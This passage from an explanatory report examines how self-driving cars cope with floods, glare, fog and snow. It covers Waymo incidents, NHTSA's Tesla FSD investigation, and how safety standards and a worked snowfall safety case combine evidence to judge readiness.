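His guess points to a weakness that tests of a single car cannot reveal. If a storm stops 100 cars within a few minutes, each needs five minutes of a remote worker's time, and ten people are on duty, the last car waits up to 50 minutes. A fallback that depends on human help can work well on other days but not when the whole fleet needs it at once.

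Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its operations before it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). By then, the car on Oak Street had been in trouble for about 40 minutes. Five days later, the company stopped service before the next storms arrived.

The Oak Street car made the opposite mistake from the one in San Antonio. It stopped where other people were getting through, though this was better than driving into the water. Elsewhere, the flooding was too much for ordinary drivers too. Barmann reports that firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater at about 10:35, and that water in part of the Mission District was about three feet deep. An ideal driver would have crossed the shallow lane on Oak Street and avoided the Mission.

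Neither Barmann nor Focal News mentions the final remedy, so their accounts don't show whether the cars in San Francisco were running it. A remedy that made cars stop for any water of unknown depth could produce the scene on Oak Street, but so could the older software, since the recall concerned faster roads.

### Tesla's supervised system in glare, fog and dust

The US investigation of Tesla concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system, so the person behind the wheel is still the driver. It covers glare, fog and airborne dust rather than snow or ordinary rain. It is relevant to driverless cars because it examines, publicly and in detail, whether a perception system can detect its own loss of visibility.

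NHTSA opened the case, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and estimated that 2.4 million Teslas had FSD. When it closed that first stage in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to recognise common conditions that were impairing its cameras or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

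Tesla developed its degradation detection system in 2021, when it began to rely on cameras alone. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Even in those three, an earlier warning might only have lowered the speed of the impact rather than prevented the crash.

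In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also said that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

The name suggests that the network receives the camera chip's raw brightness readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. That could help because a chip that distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness records a 1% difference at medium brightness as about 20 levels, while an ordinary image with 256 levels records it as about one. But raw data still contain no detail where sunlight has driven part of the chip to its maximum reading. In thick fog or dust, much of the light from the car ahead never reaches the lens. Raw readings may recover some faint contrast there, but according to the regulator, Tesla's claim was about glare.

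Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD (Supervised) requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which supports the view that drivers are responsible for noticing fog. But drivers can notice fog only if they are watching, and Tesla's public messages have often suggested that they can relax. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla whether 15 such messages were accurate. They included a post by Elon Musk that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and a company post that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". Under SAE International's definition, even a Level 5 vehicle may stop in a white-out.

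The case is now an engineering analysis, EA26002, the second stage of a US defect investigation. After this stage, the regulator can close the case or seek a recall. In July the regulator still called the defect "alleged" and gave Tesla until 12 August to answer.

### The evidence the regulator requested

The July letter sets out what an outsider would need to know to judge degradation detection in any vehicle, not just a Tesla.

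| Evidence requested | For which conditions or events |
|---|---|
| Greatest distance at which the system detects an object | Clear and well lit, fog, smoke, glare |
| Greatest distance at which it classifies an object | The same four |
| Accuracy of its measurements of relative speed | The same four |
| Time from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it | Each condition that makes the system hand over to the driver, by severity |
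| Time from recognition to a decision to stay on or hand over | The same |
| Time from first detection to an alert, and from the alert to switching off | The same |
| Time from the last visibility alert to the crash, and speed at impact | Each crash |
| Correct alarms, false alarms and misses | Two versions of the degradation detection software |

NHTSA asked Tesla to relate the distances, where it could, to measurable quantities such as visibility or fog density. If Tesla had no such measurements, it had to supply comparable test data or explain how it expected performance to change. It also had to list any conditions the system cannot recognise at all, which may be the most important item in the letter and the hardest to answer.

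Whether a warning comes in time depends on both the delays and the distances involved. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a bank of dust that becomes visible 200 metres ahead, and its cameras will have a range of only 60 metres inside the dust. The system takes two seconds to recognise the dust and another second to sound an alert. The driver, who was looking elsewhere, takes 2.5 seconds to look up and brake. By then the car has travelled 153 metres and is 47 metres from the dust. To stop within 60 metres on a dry road, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it should enter the dust at no more than about 73 km/h, which requires firm braking over those 47 metres. If recognition took two seconds longer, the car would be in the dust before the driver braked.

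An alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. A driver who has stopped watching the road is more likely to notice a chime than a yellow message, though Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often.

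The letter applies the same reasoning to unnecessary braking. It asks Tesla to identify every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections in poor visibility, and to say whether any of them caused the system to miss more real hazards. A company can easily make a car feel smoother by raising the detection threshold, and customers will notice the smoother ride long before anyone notices the missed hazards.

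NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The letter doesn't give the document's contents, so it is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

The list is incomplete as a model for winter driving. NHTSA treats ordinary rain and darkness as conditions that a car's wipers and headlights may be able to handle. It requested no distances for rain or snow and no friction estimates, which matter more on ice than in dust. It also set no pass marks for the measurements. A regulator assessing a driverless taxi for snow would need to add all three, and to measure how long the taxi takes to reach a safe place instead of the driver's reaction.

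### Failing to recognise a hazard and failing to respond

| Event | Did the system recognise the problem? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Antonio | Yes | The car slowed and drove into the flood |
| Waymo, Oak Street | Apparently, since it stopped before the water | The car blocked a passable lane |
| Tesla, the crashes NHTSA reviewed | No, or only just before the crash | The driver got a late warning or none |

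The San Antonio car had the information it needed, but its software made the wrong decision. Engineers can test for that failure in simulation without reproducing what floodwater looks like. They give the planning software a correct description of a flooded lane and check whether the car stops, then repeat the test at every speed and with traffic close behind. A change to the software's rules may fix the failure.

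Tesla's system did not detect its own loss of visibility, so its planner could not respond to it. Better rules about when to slow down would not help until the system could detect the conditions in which they apply. Testing for this failure requires realistic light and dust in front of a real camera, or recordings of them, because the failure lies in how the system interprets a poor image.

In winter, the San Antonio failure would be a taxi that correctly identifies packed snow but keeps driving too fast for it, and the Tesla failure would be the slush-covered camera that shows an empty street. Sometimes an incident could be either kind of failure. In July, Waymo filed a recall for cars that might drive at speed into motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the reasons as wrongly prioritising avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the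 zone, or both. To tell which applies, investigators need the car's record of what it detected at each moment as well as video of what it did.

The comparison does not show that Waymo's perception is better than Tesla's. Waymo's cars met floods, which are large objects in the road, while Tesla's met glare, which affects the image itself. The Teslas also had human drivers, who could have prevented some of the crashes and may have prevented many others that nobody recorded.

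### What a case report can prove

A single well-documented failure is enough to refute a claim such as "the car always stops for deep water", no matter how many miles the car drives without trouble. It can also help a company decide what else to check. Waymo said the San Antonio incident prompted it to review similar situations on faster roads, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. From the records of a failure, investigators can establish the order of events, which crash totals do not show. They might find, for example, that an alert came half a second before an impact.

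Case reports cannot show how often a failure happens. The recall report does not give the number of floods Waymo's cars had encountered on fast roads before April. Driving into one flood out of 20 would be a serious weakness, but if the cars had encountered 2,000, they might have been better than people at avoiding floods.

Nine crashes among 2.4 million Teslas may be many or few, depending on how far the cars drove in fog or glare. NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for the mileage in fog or glare, so Tesla's answer may not be enough to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

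The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The problem is worst for the crashes that matter most here, those in which the car never detected the poor visibility. A company will miss these if it searches its records for crashes in which the car flagged poor visibility. For this reason, NHTSA's definition also includes crashes in which someone identified the poor visibility afterwards or a customer alleged it.

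Publicity also distorts the sample, because a driverless car that blocks a flooded street in San Francisco soon appears in a viral video, while one that turns round before reaching the water does not.

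## How the evidence is combined into a safety case

Case reports have gaps, as does every other kind of evidence, so developers have to combine several kinds in one argument, called a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as covering a particular application in a specified environment. A safety case written for a car in Phoenix in June therefore doesn't cover the same car in Detroit in January.

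### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the taxi is acceptably safe in light snow". The developer divides this into claims narrow enough to test, attaches evidence to each one and explains why the evidence supports it. The explanation is easy to neglect, but 300 successful stops on a Swedish test track support a claim about streets in Denver only if someone has shown that the surfaces are alike.

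A defeater is a reason to doubt the argument. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, as when the taxi hits a dummy it should have detected. Others discredit the evidence. For example, a developer that relied on a rain track's nominal settings would have to withdraw part of its argument after reading Xia and colleagues' measurements. The evidence can also be sound while the conclusion is wrong, for instance because engineers ran every test on last year's software.

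### What the standards ask for

| Standard | Current edition | Scope | What developers must do about weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Levels 1 to 5 | Find weather that causes hazards when nothing is broken, and assess the remaining risk |
| ISO 34502 | First, 2022 | Automated driving on limited-access highways | Turn the physical effects of weather into test scenarios |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Products that operate without human supervision | Argue that the system is safe in its ODD, including hazards the standard does not list |
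| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Levels 3 and 4 | Set risk criteria, validate the system against them and monitor it in service |

The term "triggering condition" comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Developers using the standard look for conditions that could affect the sensors, the planning software, or the brakes and steering. If the system responds unacceptably to wet snow, they can improve it, restrict its use (for example, by excluding wet snow from the ODD) or hand control to someone else. They then assess the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. According to ISO, a second edition was still a working draft in July 2026.

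ISO requires developers to use ISO 34502 together with ISO 21448. Because ISO 34502 covers only limited-access highways, the developer of a city taxi can use its method but cannot claim conformity for ordinary streets. Engineers build the scenarios from general physical limits, such as a lidar's loss of range in rain, rather than the weaknesses of particular software. Different companies and regulators can therefore reuse the scenarios, but they need a separate analysis to find software-specific faults, such as a network that mistakes snowbanks for parked vans.

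Test objectives under ISO 34502 can be failure rates or comparisons with a competent and careful driver. The standard's example rates use the letters *x* and *y* instead of numbers, so the developer has to choose the pass mark.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, lists topics for developers to consider in a safety case. It calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add items relevant to their own ODD. A team whose vehicles drive in snow should therefore consider slush even if it isn't on a list.

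ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, also covers the service around the vehicle and the management of changes after launch. One of its examples is a design that adapts driving decisions to changes in the system's capabilities, which a taxi needs when snow shortens its detection range. However, the document covers only Levels 3 and 4. It exempts systems that were in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025, which probably includes most robotaxis on the road in 2026. ISO marked it for revision that December.

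*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 and the standard for component faults, ISO 26262, are not enough for Levels 3 to 5, and recommends adding the newer UL 4600 and ISO 5083. For Level 5, only UL 4600 would supply what is missing.

### A worked case for snowfall

A developer might claim that its taxi is acceptably safe on mapped city streets in snowfall of up to 1 mm/h, measured as the depth of water the snow would melt into. That is roughly a centimetre of fresh snow an hour. The claim is too vague to test, because the same snowfall can leave either a wet street or packed snow. The developer therefore adds a minimum friction coefficient of 0.2 and a top speed of 40 km/h. At that speed and friction, with a half-second delay before braking, the taxi needs 37 metres to stop. The developer adds a margin and requires the taxi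 to detect pedestrians at 45 metres.

The figures below are invented, but a real case would need figures of the same kind.

| Claim | Evidence | Pass criterion | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: the taxi detects anyone in its path in time to stop | Recordings from real snow, track tests with dummies, simulation of rare combinations | Continuous tracking from 45 m, with at most one late detection in 2,000 encounters | Wet flakes that stick to the sensor covers, a kind of snow missing from the recordings |
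| Vehicle control: it can stop and keep its lane on packed snow | Braking and cornering on snow tracks with measured friction | Stops within 37 m from 40 km/h and stays in its lane in 300 runs out of 300 | Polished ice at junctions on the taxi's routes |
| Recognition of excess snow: it stops normal driving when snow exceeds the limit | Drives through real squalls, close to weather instruments | Starts its fallback within 10 seconds in 59 squalls out of 59 | Slush that covers a camera and also disables the check on that camera |
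| Safe stopping: it gets out of the traffic and its passengers can get help | Stops on snowy streets, surveys of kerbs after ploughing, a drill in which many taxis stop at once | Leaves the traffic lane within three minutes in 299 stops out of 299, and remote staff answer within two minutes | Snowbanks that fill the stopping places, or more calls than the staff can answer |

The developer derives the perception criterion by allowing late detections to cause at most 0.5 injuries per million miles in snow. If someone steps out in front of the taxi once every 1,000 miles, and every late detection injures someone, at most one in 2,000 encounters can involve a late detection. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 6,000 encounters without a late detection, or 6 million miles in snow.

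Recordings can supply the encounters much sooner, because the taxi passes many people on the pavement and engineers can check how early it detected each of them. But the safety case needs a separate argument for this substitution, since someone walking in full view is easier to detect than someone who steps out from behind a van.

The pass criterion measures the start of the fallback because recognising the danger is not enough, as the San Antonio flood showed. It also has to limit needless stops, or a taxi could pass by pulling over whenever snow starts to fall. By the 3/*n* rule, 59 successes in a row support a claim of at least 95% reliability. Taxis in the same squall don't count as separate trials, so the developer may need several winters or several cities to collect enough.

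If surveyors find junctions with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the braking tests remain valid, but the assumption about friction is wrong. The taxi would need about 68 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but it is only required to detect a pedestrian at 45 metres. The developer could repair the safety case by making the taxi approach junctions at 30 km/h, because it could then stop in 40 metres.

The claims also depend on one another. If managers raise the top speed to 50 km/h to shorten trips, the stopping distance on packed snow grows to 56 metres. The perception evidence then no longer supports the main claim, even though the perception software hasn't changed. An engineer can spot this problem if the safety case records where the 45 metres came from, but it would be hard to find in a folder of passed tests.

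### What developers publish

Waymo describes its winter programme in four steps. Its engineers first sort winter roads into types, such as icy, slushy, well ploughed, lightly dusted and marked by tyre tracks, to understand the challenge. They then design sensor cleaning and software that adjusts driving to the available traction. They validate these designs in real snow, on closed courses where cars lose traction on ice, and in simulations of rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Finally, the company scales up by opening a service with guidelines on when local conditions allow it to run.

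In November 2025, Waymo was testing in heavier snow and starting to drive in Minneapolis (Waymo, 2025). In February 2026, it was still validating its newest system in "some of the snowiest cities in the country" (Waymo, 2026). Its winter announcements don't include a pass mark that the cars had to meet before public rides began in Denver or driverless testing began in Detroit.

Waymo's approval process is better documented. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether a new release is ready. They include hazard analysis, avoiding collisions that other road users start, predicted crash rates, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and monitoring in service. None is specifically about weather, which is considered through the ODD. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although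 single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

| Published by Waymo | Taken on trust |
|---|---|
| The twelve criteria and who approves a release | The target for each criterion and the scores |
| The types of winter test | Miss rates, stopping distances and crash rates in snow |
| That local guidelines will limit winter service | The snowfall or friction at which service stops |

Favarò and colleagues left out the targets because they think the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. That is a good reason not to propose one target for everybody, but a weaker reason for a company to withhold its own.

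Two self-driving truck developers have released information about their safety cases. Aurora has published the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik has announced a framework for assessing its own. Outsiders can use an outline like Aurora's to check whether a topic is missing, but not to judge the quality of the evidence.

### Whose driving sets the standard

In an earlier invented example, human drivers had 2.02 crashes per million miles overall and 4 in snow. If careful drivers have 2.5 in snow, a self-driving taxi that has 3 in snow passes when compared with the average driver in snow, but fails when compared with careful drivers in snow or with human drivers overall.

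The average driver in the same snow is the right comparison for a self-driving taxi's total crashes, provided people would otherwise have driven in that snow. The average driver across all weather is an attractive standard because an injury matters just as much to a passenger when it is snowing, but it would exclude a taxi that crashes less often in snow than the drivers it would replace. A careful driver is a better standard for judging an individual crash, since few people would excuse a taxi for hitting someone on the grounds that distracted drivers do too.

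Waymo uses both kinds of comparison. Favarò and colleagues describe one criterion based on human crash rates and another that uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) similarly defines a competent and careful driver as skilled, law-abiding and continuously attentive. But it leaves most anticipation out of the common evaluation. Its tests begin once a danger affects the driving, and it leaves earlier precautions to competition between manufacturers.

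In snow, much of a driver's skill lies in precautions such as slowing down before a hazard appears. If a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 50 km/h on packed snow, a careful driver with a one-second reaction time could not stop in time from that speed either. The crash would therefore count as unpreventable if the comparison started at the taxi's own speed. But a careful driver might have been doing 40 km/h and stopped in 43 metres. The comparison should model the speed a careful human driver would have chosen before the pedestrian appeared.

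### Slow driving and refused trips

Favarò and colleagues count some kinds of caution as failures. In one of their criteria, they compare improper stops, slow driving and strandings (where somebody has to retrieve the car) with target rates, and consider delays to other traffic. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could reduce its predicted crash rate by making the cars stop whenever they were uncertain. Cars that never leave the depot do not affect these figures.

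Suppose 1,000 people request a taxi during a snowfall. The operator refuses 600 of them and completes 380 trips, and 20 cars get stranded mid-trip. The operator completes 38% of the trips requested and 95% of the trips it starts. Only the 95% figure bears on how safely the cars drive.

The cars that got stuck in the San Francisco storm of 18 November provide evidence about driving, unlike the rides that Waymo refused afterwards. Refusing a trip is a legitimate way to control risk at Level 4, but it counts against a Level 5 claim if ordinary drivers could reasonably have made the trip.

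### Who checks the case

At Waymo, the person responsible for each test method reports on a new release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. A separate team writes the safety case, which makes it easier to find defeaters (reasons the argument could be wrong) that the testers might overlook. Another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. Waymo's *A blueprint for AV safety* (2023) adds a method for assessing the argument's credibility. These precautions are useful, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to launch the service.

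CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings* (2025) describes an outside audit of Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes. The testing company TÜV SÜD had already reviewed Waymo's first-responder programme. An auditor can confirm that a company has a sound procedure for setting snow limits without establishing that the limits are right.

On 14 August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, approved an update to Waymo's passenger safety plan covering unaccompanied minors and rider safety during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026). Three months later, a passenger in the San Francisco storm could not reach Waymo's support staff. Reviewing the written plan could not show how it would work when many cars stopped at once.

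An auditor could test perception in snow more directly by withholding recordings of real storms from the developer and running each new release on them. The recordings would have to come from the developer's own model of car, because different sensors would produce different data. They would also be easier to check than test mileage. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association notes that companies usually keep road-test results confidential, and that regulators find such large datasets hard to reanalyse.

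### What to repeat after a software update

Waymo applies the same readiness review to safety-relevant software updates as to new cities and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Favarò and colleagues allow engineers to reuse data from earlier releases if they remain "behaviorally relevant", so engineers need not repeat every test. The Japanese carmakers are stricter about mileage. They say a developer must accumulate it again after modifying the system, which is one reason they prefer scenario tests.

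In the snowfall case, the evidence that has to be renewed depends on what changed. If the perception network is new, engineers must replay all the snow recordings and repeat the squall tests, because recognising excess snow also relies on perception. The braking results remain valid if the tyres and control software are the same. New tyres would invalidate the braking results but not the results from the snow recordings and squall tests. Cutting the number of remote staff would affect only the evidence for safe stopping.

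Favarò and colleagues describe releasing software to the fleet in phases and watching for unexpected behaviour. If the release goes out in July, nobody will see how it behaves in snow until winter. A developer could treat the first snowfall as a second rollout and send out only a few cars.

### Adding one condition at a time

Level 4 developers can choose how much they have to prove. For example, Favarò and colleagues describe a company adding denser fog to the ODD once it has enough confidence. Its safety board can also cap the fleet's mileage and divide it among cities. Favarò and colleagues note that the same permitted range of rainfall may pose different risks in two cities, because the weather within that range differs.

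Capping the miles a fleet drives in snow limits the harm while evidence is scarce. If a developer can show only that the injury rate in light snow is below 10 per million miles, a fleet limited to 20,000 miles in light snow should cause fewer than 0.2 injuries on average. That is too few miles to estimate the injury rate well, but the fleet would record thousands of encounters with pedestrians as evidence for the perception claim.

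Schäfer and Cichon propose building an ODD from small pieces called micro-ODDs. They divided one locomotive manoeuvre into four pieces and ran 56 tests. That was few enough that they could examine the failures and trace many of them to particular weaknesses. A taxi developer could start with light snow by day on ploughed streets, then add darkness, and later unploughed streets.

The developer also has to test conditions in combination, and six conditions already form 15 pairs. Conditions can change during a trip, for instance when snow begins at dusk. A Level 4 developer can exclude any untested combination from the car's operating domain, as long as the car recognises it and stops safely.

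### Conditions nobody listed

A Level 5 safety case must cover every condition a typical driver could manage, including combinations that were never tested and conditions the engineers never thought of. The developer therefore needs an argument about the conditions its tests don't cover, no matter how many tests it runs.

Part of that argument can come from physics. The Japanese carmakers point out that the word "rain" is enough for people, but engineers need to know how much it weakens sensor signals and reduces grip. The carmakers classify disturbances by their effects on perception, traffic and the vehicle's motion. Results from testing a given loss of sensor range and friction may also apply to unlisted conditions with the same effects, such as blowing snow or freezing fog.

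Physics does not predict every software error. For example, a network may receive a clear image of a snow-covered sign and misread it. The Japanese framework also evaluates only accidents that are both foreseeable and preventable. Preventable accidents that nobody foresaw would be recorded and used to improve later systems. A Level 5 developer would find it hard to defend excluding such an accident from the evaluation if other drivers on the same road had coped.

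Schäfer and Cichon instead used plain cubes as obstacles, because a list of animals and other objects can never be complete. A vehicle that stops for any solid object does not need to identify it. This approach is less helpful for a ridge of slush, because the vehicle has to decide whether it can drive over the slush.

Developers can also track how often they encounter something new, as Favarò and colleagues do with high-injury scenarios to judge how many remain unknown. To estimate the chance that the next trip will bring a new type of difficulty, a standard statistical method divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of trips. If 10,000 trips in snow have revealed 40 types of difficulty, five of them only once, the estimated chance is about one in 2,000. A national fleet making 50,000 such trips a day would initially encounter something new on about 25 of them. The estimate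 covers only the places and winters in the sample, and it leaves out new difficulties that nobody noticed.

A Level 4 taxi can handle those 25 trips correctly by stopping safely, but a Level 5 vehicle has to continue whenever a typical driver reasonably would. Independent testers could check this by choosing roads and storms unfamiliar to the developer and sending ordinary drivers along the same routes for comparison. To show that the vehicle makes an acceptable decision in at least 95% of unfamiliar conditions, they would need 59 successes in a row, each in a different unfamiliar condition.
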